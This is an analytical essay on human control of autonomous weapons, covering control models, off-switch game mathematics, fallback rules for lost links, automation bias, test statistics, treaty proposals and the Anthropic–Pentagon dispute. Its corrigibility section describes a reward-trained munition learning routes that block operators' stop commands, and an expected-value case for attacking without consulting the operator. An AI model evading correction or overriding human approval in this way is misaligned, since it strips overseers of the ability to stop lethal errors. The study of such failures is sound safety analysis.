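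The argument is stronger if people and machines make different mistakes. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini point to tests in which image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes a person would easily avoid. An operator could therefore catch some of a weapon's worst errors even if the weapon misidentified fewer targets than soldiers do on average.

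Suppose 1% of a munition's proposed attacks are wrong, and its operator misses one error in ten. If the operator's errors are unrelated to the software's, 0.1% of proposed attacks will be wrong and still go ahead. But if the operator sees only the image that caused the software's error, such as one of a lorry half hidden by smoke, the figure may stay close to 1%.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the usual example of a person who caught a machine's error. In 1983, a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch, and Petrov decided not to alert his superiors because he believed, correctly, that the warning was false (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*).

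Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, had the opposite experience. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire, his men fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but he still wants people to make lethal decisions in close combat, where they have to infer what others intend. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

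### What happens if the operator says nothing

Human control comes in three main degrees. A weapon may need a person's approval for each attack (which militaries call "in the loop"), attack by itself while a person supervises and can veto the attack ("on the loop"), or operate without contact after launch ("off the loop").

Approval and veto look similar on a screen but have opposite defaults when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose the radar-hunting munition finds a match at minute 12, while the operator is busy with another munition. It holds fire if it needs approval, but attacks if the operator has only a veto. A broken link has the same effect as a distracted operator, unless the designers add a rule for it.

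A veto also requires the operator to notice the problem in time. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) mentions a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for only three minutes. The drone capsized a tugboat, and the Coast Guard rescued the captain.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's model

In 2013, the British organisation Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase became popular with diplomats partly because it was vague. The UN's expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, tried to specify what "meaningful human control" means.

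They argue that human control must serve three purposes. The person must be able to keep a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. It must also be possible to hold someone criminally responsible, because a commander could otherwise blame an unlawful strike on an error that nobody could have predicted. Finally, a moral agent must make any decision to take a life, out of respect for the people it affects, including enemy soldiers.

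Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The two strictest levels would apply by default, and states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

| Level | Who does what | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
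| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | By agreed exception, such as for planned strikes or in places without civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | By agreed exception, only for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Not at all, unless area and time are so narrow that the choice is still traceable to a person |

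An exception would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Loitering, learned behaviour and swarming are reasons for stricter control because they make a weapon harder to predict. The radar-hunting munition loiters, looks for targets of opportunity and attacks vehicles with crews, so under this model a person would have to choose each radar, and the munition would not be allowed to search alone for half an hour.

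British experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that confining a weapon to a set area may not be enough. An early version could only find targets on its own, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force therefore had the missile modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

The model's weak point is the exception at level 5, which doesn't specify how narrow the area and time have to be. A torpedo that homes in on the only ship in sight probably qualifies, and a munition that operates in a 10 km box for 30 minutes probably does not, but many real weapons fall between the two.

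### Control without contact

Wood (2026) argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can reach it. A thermostat carries out its owner's wishes while the owner is asleep. Likewise, a commander who understands a weapon's limitations and sets its area, time and target profile accordingly has extended their will through it. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. Its users might keep it away from building sites, or launch it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using heavy machinery.

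On this view, control depends on who sets the weapon's rules, even if nobody is watching when it fires. Wood notes that a soldier who throws a grenade into a building also cannot call it back or be certain who is inside. Requiring direct control over each attack would rule out anti-missile systems that almost nobody objects to. But he does exclude weapons that keep learning in the field, because their users can no longer know what they have launched.

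This is a good argument about responsibility but a weaker one about safety. Wood says that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air still controls it, but uses that control negligently. Control in this sense establishes who is to blame, but it doesn't let the shooter stop the bullet after firing. A grenade explodes within seconds, whereas the munition searches for half an hour, during which a ceasefire may begin or a school bus may arrive. Wood accepts that longer times and distances between launch and impact require more extensive precautions. His disagreement with Amoroso and Tamburrini is therefore partly about how far precautions can make up for losing contact with the munition.

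### A machine that accepts correction

A stop command works only if the weapon obeys it. Most current weapons cannot resist one, but a weapon that learns from rewards could learn behaviour that prevents the command from working. Suppose developers reward a munition in simulation for every radar it destroys, and a simulated operator sometimes calls off attacks. The munition gets more reward when it flies behind ridges that block the radio signal, because the operator cannot call off the attack. Training may therefore favour those routes even if the munition has no instinct for self-preservation.

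Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it and does not work against them. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best result they found was a machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Such a machine has no reason to keep its switch working.

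Hadfield-Menell's group proposed a different solution, in which the machine tries to do what the human wants but is unsure what that is. It has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Let U be the action's value to the human, with zero for switching off. If the machine decides alone, the best it can expect is

max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the machine considers possible. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring is then worth

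E[max(U, 0)]

This is never less than the first value, because the human removes only the bad outcomes. If the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, deferring is strictly better.

Suppose the munition has found a radar. It estimates a probability of 0.8 that the commander would value the attack at +10, and a probability of 0.2 that something is wrong and the value is −20. Attacking without asking is worth

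0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the munition asks, the operator allows the good attack and stops the bad one, so asking is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the machine is uncertain about the attack's value. If it is sure that the attack is worth +10, asking first is also worth 10, so it gains nothing by asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also concluded that a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone only while it remains uncertain. They used machine-learning models that infer a person's preferences from their choices. A weapon that becomes confident too soon, perhaps because its training data are narrow, loses that reason.

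The other assumption is that the human judges well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. If the operator in the example makes the right decision with probability q, whether the attack is good or bad, asking is worth

0.8 × 10 × q − 0.2 × 20 × (1 − q) = 12q − 4

This exceeds 4 only if q is greater than two-thirds. In the group's model of human error, people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, but a tired operator during an air attack could easily make them when the stakes are high.

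### Why stopping may need to be a fixed rule

The operator's decision is useful because it gives the machine information about U. Hadfield-Menell's group contrasts it with a lightning strike, which could also switch the machine off but provides no information about whether the action was good. A lost radio link doesn't provide that information either.

If the link fails with probability p and the munition must abort when it gets no answer, asking an operator who always judges correctly has an expected value of 8(1 − p).

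| Chance that the link fails | Value of asking | Value of attacking without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 4 |
| 25% | 6 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 75% | 2 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 4 |

When p is above 0.5, attacking without asking has the higher expected value. If the operator is right only 90% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.41. A munition that chose by expected value would therefore consult its operator only when communications were good.

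This calculation is correct if the estimates are. But the 0.8 and the 0.2 come from the munition's own software, and the operator is there to catch its mistakes. If the true chance of a bad attack is 0.4, attacking without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. The value becomes negative once that chance exceeds one-third. When the link is dead, the munition cannot detect that its estimate of 0.2 is too low.

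For this reason, some designers want stopping to be a fixed rule that the machine cannot weigh against other goals. A separate monitor could require a fresh signal from the operator every few seconds and disarm the warhead if none arrived. The software that assigns value to radars could not override the monitor. However, the rule also stops good attacks whenever the link fails, and an enemy may trigger it on purpose.

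### What to do when the link drops

Designers can choose among at least five fallback behaviours, including disarming at once, and each suits a different moment in the mission.

| Fallback | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Needs no further decision about targets | The radar survives and may shoot down an aircraft |
| Return | May restore the link on the way | An armed munition flies towards friendly troops |
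| Wait | Gives the link time to recover | Fuel runs down and the information gets older |
| Continue against a target a person has chosen | Carries out a human decision | Nobody can cancel it if the situation changes |
| Select a new target | The mission goes on | The weapon makes the choice that the operator was there to check |

Waiting is often worthwhile because many interruptions are short. A loitering munition can usually wait, though a missile in its final dive cannot. Suppose the link has a 60% chance of being down, and half of all failures clear within two minutes. A munition that can wait two minutes then has only a 30% chance of getting no answer. Asking is worth 8 × 0.7, or 5.6, which is again better than attacking without asking.

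When the link fails, letting a weapon continue toward a target that a person chose is easier to defend than letting it select a new one. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign their highest level of human control to a missile locked on a target that a person selected in advance, even though nobody can recall it. This reasoning weakens as the time to impact grows. If the munition is 20 seconds from impact when the link fails, a civilian vehicle travelling at 40 km/h can reach the target only from within about 220 metres, an area the operator has probably just seen. With two minutes left, the vehicle could come from 1.3 km away.

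A designer could combine these options. If the link fails before an operator has approved a target, the munition might wait two minutes for it to return and then dive into empty ground. If the link fails after approval, the munition might continue only if it is within 20 seconds of impact. It would never select a new target on its own. A commander whose aircraft are about to cross the box may find this too restrictive, but would have to accept that any looser rule removes the human safeguard.

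Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes an attack with no such safeguard. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones that their operators could no longer control flew towards Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. Developers had trained them to attack fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people who were running for shelter, killing them. Moffett calls it the first reported case of autonomous weapons being used against civilians, although he says the civilians were not the target. An operator with a live picture might have aborted the attack, but would have had no time to react if the flight error came in the last second or two.

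### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can detect, classify and engage incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft while people were supervising the system. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control.

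The advocacy group ARI, which wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, draws on work by John Hawley to explain the two cases. In the Tornado shooting, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Army then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone had to take a deliberate step before firing. On 2 April, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparatory step. The system already had a target, so the change automatically started an engagement. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

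The second case is more worrying for supporters of human control because the Army had added a human step specifically to prevent another accident, and the person who carried it out did not know it amounted to permission to fire. A stop or approval control therefore needs the same testing as any other component, including with tired operators and misleading displays.

### How readily people follow a machine

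Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's output *automation bias*. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that it gets worse when a person's only role is to override decisions the machine has already made, which would weaken the case for the veto.

In two experiments on simulated military decisions, Holbrook and colleagues showed more than 500 participants images of possible targets and asked them to separate enemies from civilians (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice contained no information about the targets. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

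Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after receiving advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could lead operators to rely on AI too much, and that they need thorough training.

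Neither experiment used a sample of serving soldiers, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Real responsibility might make people more careful, while fatigue and fear might make them less careful. Studies of civilian tasks are consistent with the first experiment. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites Wharton School research in which people followed an AI system's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time.

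ARI proposes a legal requirement that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. It cites evidence that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven. Some of this evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who had to understand a road rather than a battlefield. ARI also says that operators cannot meaningfully override a system in engagements of ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second rule, though it presents the five seconds as a minimum and not a guarantee. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, so it might not have applied to either Patriot shooting.

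Five seconds is also far less time than the radar-hunting munition allows, since it can send a picture and circle for two minutes while the operator examines it. The operator has less time for each request when supervising many munitions. If one operator supervises 20 munitions and each finds a possible target every five minutes, four requests arrive per minute, which leaves 15 seconds for each. The commander can restore the time only by adding operators or launching fewer munitions.

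### Approving an action without seeing its aim

Even an attentive operator with enough time may not know why the machine proposed an attack. Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, makes this objection in an April 2026 essay, published in Italian as *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata sull’IA è un’illusione*. He argues that an "intention gap" separates what an AI system calculates from what a person can understand before the attack. He considers the debate about humans in the loop a distraction from this gap and wants more research into the systems' inner workings.

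The munition that learned to attack the largest cluster of warm vehicles might find a radar surrounded by lorries and propose an attack. The operator sees a genuine radar and approves, without learning that the munition chose the site because of the lorries. After ten such approvals, the commander may trust the munition to search alone. If the largest cluster on the next mission is a civilian convoy, the munition would attack it without an operator's review.

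But if the munition still needed approval, the operator would see the convoy and could refuse. A hidden aim matters less when the operator can recognize a wrong target than when people approve something whose consequences they cannot see, such as a list of 200 targets or a plan for a whole swarm. INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes a related danger, in which commanders act on a model's output because it looks coherent instead of checking it against what is happening on the ground.

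A reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, *measure what the machine does not what it means*, rejects describing the software as having intentions and compares it to a thermostat, which does not want the room to be warm. It argues that developers should instead measure each component's error rate under realistic and hostile conditions and publish the results. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk strike has to know how the missile performs and when it fails, but does not have to understand the guidance algorithm.

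The reply cites the American strike that killed more than a hundred children at a school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. A preliminary military investigation found that the strike relied on outdated intelligence. People approved it, although public satellite images would have shown a sports field beside the building. A program that checked the age of the target data against newer images would plausibly have raised an alarm. American commanders have confirmed only that AI tools processed intelligence during the campaign, so the strike is better evidence about careless approval than about machines with hidden aims.

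Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) objects that human judgement remained central to targeting in the same war. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Maoz's doubt that the people who take part understand what they are approving.

Published error rates would help an operator decide when to be suspicious, for example if the munition is known to confuse drilling rigs with radars. But these rates cover only tested conditions, and the argument for a human operator is that the munition may meet conditions nobody thought to test. The LessWrong reply agrees with Maoz that researchers should study the internal workings of these systems. Such work might reveal before launch that a munition responds to lorries, which an operator with 15 seconds and a picture of a radar would have no reason to suspect.

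## The case for prohibiting weapons whose behaviour cannot be predicted

Every safeguard discussed so far depends on somebody knowing roughly what the weapon will do. A commander who draws a search box has to estimate the risk of error inside it, and an operator has to know when to doubt the weapon. Supporters of prohibition argue that nobody has this knowledge for some weapons, and that armed forces should not use them at all.

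The best argument for prohibition is legal. Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If nobody can predict how the radar-hunting munition would behave among unfamiliar traffic, the commander cannot make that judgement. The decision to launch is wrong even if the munition hits only radars, just as firing blindly through a door is wrong even if only an enemy is behind it. The 1907 limit on drifting mines fits this reasoning, because whoever lays a mine that drifts for weeks cannot know which ship it will hit.

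### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. The treaty would restrict the targets, area, duration and scale of use of all other autonomous weapons, and would require human supervision. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the Red Cross repeated its call for both bans in November 2026.

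The ban on targeting people would cover a sentry gun that fires at human body heat without an operator's approval. It probably would not cover the radar-hunting munition, which targets radars, although the attacks may kill their crews. Whether the munition is predictable enough depends on its software and on where a commander sends it. A munition that rewrites its targeting software in flight would be an obvious candidate for the ban on unpredictable weapons.

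Deciding how much unpredictability is too much is difficult. Nobody can predict exactly where a single artillery shell will land, but gunners know from experience how widely shells scatter, so they can estimate the danger to a house 200 metres from the target. The user of a trained recognition system may not know its error rate or which circumstances raise it. A workable ban could therefore prohibit using a weapon unless the user has good evidence of an upper limit on its errors in the conditions of the planned attack. The Red Cross has not proposed a figure for that limit.

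### What Human Rights Watch adds

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) gives several reasons for a treaty. Autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they cannot understand subtle signs of what people intend. Biases in their algorithms could lead to disproportionate harm to people of colour, women and people with disabilities. The organisation is also concerned that police could use the same weapons at a protest.

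It also argues that opaque and unpredictable weapons would make it hard to hold an operator or developer accountable. An operator could truthfully say that nobody foresaw the mistake, though a prosecutor could reply that launching a weapon known to be unpredictable was itself reckless. A ban would make the prosecutor's argument much easier by removing the need to prove that anyone foresaw the particular mistake.

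### Objections that a perfect weapon would not remove

If engineers built a munition that never attacked the wrong target, worries about misidentification and bias would disappear, along with most of the worry about accountability, because there would be no accidents to explain.

Other objections apply even to a flawless machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini require that a moral agent decide to take a life, and such a machine still does not understand what a life is. Political objections may even become stronger, because a government that risks no soldiers of its own may go to war more readily, and a ruler with obedient machines need not fear that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd.

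These objections have their own difficulties. A sea mine also kills without a moral agent present, so anyone who objects to the munition on grounds of dignity has to explain why choosing among targets makes it worse than a mine. People in the area might also prefer a machine that kills fewer of them to a soldier who understands what killing means. Test results cannot settle this argument, though they bear directly on the argument from unpredictability. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people draws on both arguments, because software is bad at recognising who is a lawful target and many people think a machine should not kill a person even when it identifies a lawful target correctly.

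### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose engineers fly the munition n times and it never makes an unintended engagement. Let p be the true chance of one on each flight. If the flights are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

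p ≈ 3/n

| Clean flights | Upper bound on the failure rate | Unintended engagements at that rate in 10,000 launches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 flights without a failure. At half an hour each, that is 15,000 hours in the air. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 flights.

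Counting vehicles instead of flights would not save the engineers any effort. The munition judges 200 vehicles on each flight over the full search box, so in 300 clean flights it would judge 60,000 correctly, which limits the error rate to 3/60,000, or 0.005% per vehicle. The next flight also involves 200 vehicles, so the limit on its chance of an error is 200 × 0.005%, or 1%, the same as when the engineers count flights.

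Because 1% is an upper bound, a munition with 300 clean flights may have a failure rate far below it, and its makers may have other grounds for thinking so, such as a proof that its run-time monitor works. They can also run 30,000 simulated flights quickly and cheaply. But the bound from those flights applies to the munition's behaviour in the simulator, which may lack the conditions that would make it fail in a real valley.

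### An enemy who chooses the conditions

The calculation assumes that test flights are representative of later use. The Pentagon had run more than twice as many tests of its self-destructing mines as it needed to establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Yet the mines appear to have failed far more often in Kuwait, where the Iraqis had not been trying to make them fail.

An enemy who tries to trigger errors can cause far more of them than tests would suggest. Suppose the munition always mistakes a lorry for a radar if the lorry carries poles in a certain arrangement, and that one test flight in 10,000 comes across such a lorry, giving an average failure rate of 0.01%. A programme of 300 flights would have a 97% chance of missing the problem, in which case its engineers would report no failures.

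Suppose the enemy notices that two munitions in a row have dived on lorries with poles. Its troops can put poles on every old lorry they own, so that the other side wastes a munition on each. A less scrupulous enemy could put poles on a civilian convoy and blame the other side for the massacre. The failure rate in that area rises from 0.01% to nearly 100%, although nothing in the munition has changed. More test flights under the old conditions would not have lowered the new rate, because 0.01% was an average over conditions that the enemy has since replaced.

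Testers can look for such weaknesses by paying a team to play the enemy, and engineers can repair every weakness the team finds. But if the team finds nothing in 300 attempts, the engineers cannot conclude that the enemy's chance of success is below 1%. The team's ideas are not a random sample of the enemy's, and the enemy may have months to experiment on captured munitions.

### Testing and re-approval under Directive 3000.09

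A Department of Defense directive requires tests to show that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also analyse unexpected emergent behaviour and repeatedly probe the system's defences against cyber-attack. The directive calls for a standard that matches the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by outsiders, but it does not set a number of trials.

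Most autonomous weapons need a second senior review before fielding. In that review, officials must verify that the weapon has a monitoring regime to detect changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Testing continues once the weapon is in service. When engineers change the system, they must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features and test any new operating state it creates. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them. An enemy who starts putting poles on lorries could therefore trigger a review even if the munition's software stayed the same.

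These rules handle an enemy who adapts better than a single round of testing would, but fast reprogramming makes statistical proof difficult. Strictly, each new version of the software starts with no clean flights. If engineers update the munition every two weeks, they would need more than 2,000 flights a day to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 for each version. In practice, they carry over evidence from the parts they did not change. This is reasonable for a separate monitor but harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining it on one kind of lorry can change how it classifies others.

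Monitoring also puts bystanders at risk, because a new weakness may first become apparent when a weapon in service strikes the wrong target. The department accepts some of this risk. When it released its current directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, then head of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. Instead, the directive sets requirements for each weapon.

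The update the White House ordered in June 2026 could change those requirements. Gallego (2026) asked the department how it would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing to field weapons sooner. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, can imagine AI choosing targets, but he told a conference that people need confidence it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

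### ASIMOV and the public record of tests

DARPA announced its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) in 2024 to try to measure part of that confidence. Contractors in the programme, which does not build weapons, create simulated military scenarios and vary them to make the decisions ethically easier or harder. They are developing benchmarks for how difficult a scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it in line with military values.

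Such benchmarks could show a commander which situations a weapon cannot handle reliably. The munition might score well against a radar alone in a desert but badly against one beside a market, so a commander could use it only in the desert. But DARPA does not appear to have published scores for any weapon, and, as with other tests, an enemy can create a scenario that the benchmark does not include.

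No military appears to have published, in 2025 or 2026, how many trials an autonomous weapon went through and how many ended in an unintended engagement. The public record consists mostly of single incidents, such as the US Navy drone that capsized a tugboat, and demonstrations without error rates, such as the British trial in Texas in March 2026. Armies have a good reason for secrecy, because an enemy could use a published list of failures to work out how to alter its lorries to fool the weapon. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a government's claim that its weapon is predictable. A treaty banning unpredictable weapons would need a way to check such claims, perhaps by letting inspectors examine test data in confidence.

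### Soldiers as the standard

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, expects machines eventually to break the law of war less often than soldiers do. He argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, and that it does not act out of anger, fear or revenge. It could also record abuses that soldiers would cover up for one another. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants. He does not claim that current machines meet this standard, and he has favoured a moratorium over a permanent ban.

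Others apply the same comparison to honest mistakes. If the weapon that replaces a banned munition makes more errors, the ban leads to more deaths. This is the most serious objection to prohibition, because a demand for near-perfection may keep a worse alternative in use. The comparison also makes testing much more practical. If soldiers in a similar task attack the wrong target 5% of the time, 60 trials without an error are enough to support the claim that the munition does better. Supporting a claim that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 such trials.

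Measuring the error rates of the weapon and of soldiers under the same conditions, including an enemy trying to cause mistakes, would settle the matter for a particular weapon, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Even if the average error rates were equal, the risks could differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each carry out one attack and have a 1% chance of error. If their errors are independent, about 10 attacks go wrong, and more than 20 almost never do. Now suppose 1,000 identical munitions attack on the same day, and there is a 1% chance that something about that day, such as an unusual haze, makes all of them fail. The average number of failures is again 10, but either none fail or all 1,000 do. A commander can stop after the first bad strikes only if the munitions are launched one at a time rather than all together.

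### Autonomous defences already in service

Horowitz, a political scientist who has since left the Pentagon, points out that militaries have used autonomous defensive weapons for decades. The US Navy has had the Phalanx gun since about 1980, and many other navies use it or a similar system. He thinks people who describe autonomous weapons as a future danger overlook this experience, and that a broad ban could prohibit systems that protect crews from missiles too fast for humans to react to.

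This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to ban every autonomous weapon. It is weaker against the Red Cross, which would restrict such guns rather than prohibit them because they fire at objects in fairly predictable surroundings. Their long service is also weak evidence of how a munition would perform when searching a valley, where many more harmless objects resemble a target. The Patriot shootings show that even supervised defences can hit friendly aircraft.

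A ban would also be hard to enforce. The same drone can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how its user sets it up, so an inspector who looks at the hardware may learn nothing about how it will fight. States that keep a ban could face an enemy that does not. Supporters of a treaty can answer that a ban would still affect what companies are willing to sell and what officers are willing to order, though this effect would be weaker in a country that ignores the treaty.

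### Anthropic, the Pentagon and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic tried to set its own limit on the Pentagon's use of its Claude language models. The Pentagon had begun using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, but in September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

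In its public statement, Anthropic accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". But it said that current frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are not reliable enough to power them, and that the department had not taken up its offer of joint research to improve their reliability. Anthropic's position is narrower than Human Rights Watch's, because better evidence of reliability could remove its objection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day, as Fortune (2026) reported. He was comparing soldiers with present machines, whereas Arkin's claim is about future ones.

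The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. He still demanded access to Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The department mainly objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations its product may support. Emil Michael, an undersecretary, accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of wanting to control the military personally. When Anthropic refused to give way by the 27 February deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate it a supply chain risk, which bars military contractors from using its models in their Pentagon work.

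Human Rights Watch saw the decision as a sign that the Pentagon would not keep meaningful safeguards. It also wrote that a January 2026 department memo had apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. That reading seems too strong, because in June AP still described the requirement as part of the current directive.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of the deadline. It accepted "any lawful use" but, according to its national security chief, supplies its models only through the cloud. Volpi Hiebert recounts her argument in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*: autonomous systems need to run a model on the device, so a cloud-only model cannot become part of a weapon. This replaces a rule about purpose with a technical limit. The limit would keep an OpenAI model off the radar-hunting munition, but it would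 not by itself stop an army from using the model to draw up a target list and sending the list to munitions that attack without further review. Protection against this would have to come from the law, Pentagon policy or other contract terms.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic had trained some restrictions into the model, which had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Both sides were therefore arguing about predictability. Anthropic feared that a model controlling a weapon would attack when it should not, while the Pentagon feared that built-in limits would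 make a model refuse when it was needed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The ruling did not decide whether language models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In August, a federal judge in California had struck down a parallel designation under another law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive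 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

### Where the UN talks stand

A company can withhold its own product, but only states can prohibit a class of weapon. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the Amended Mines Protocol. The Convention's 128 member states act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

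A group of government experts worked on a draft text from 2024 to 2026. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states wanting to start negotiations based on it rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the peace organisation WILPF. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, their chair told a United Nations committee. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument.

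The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

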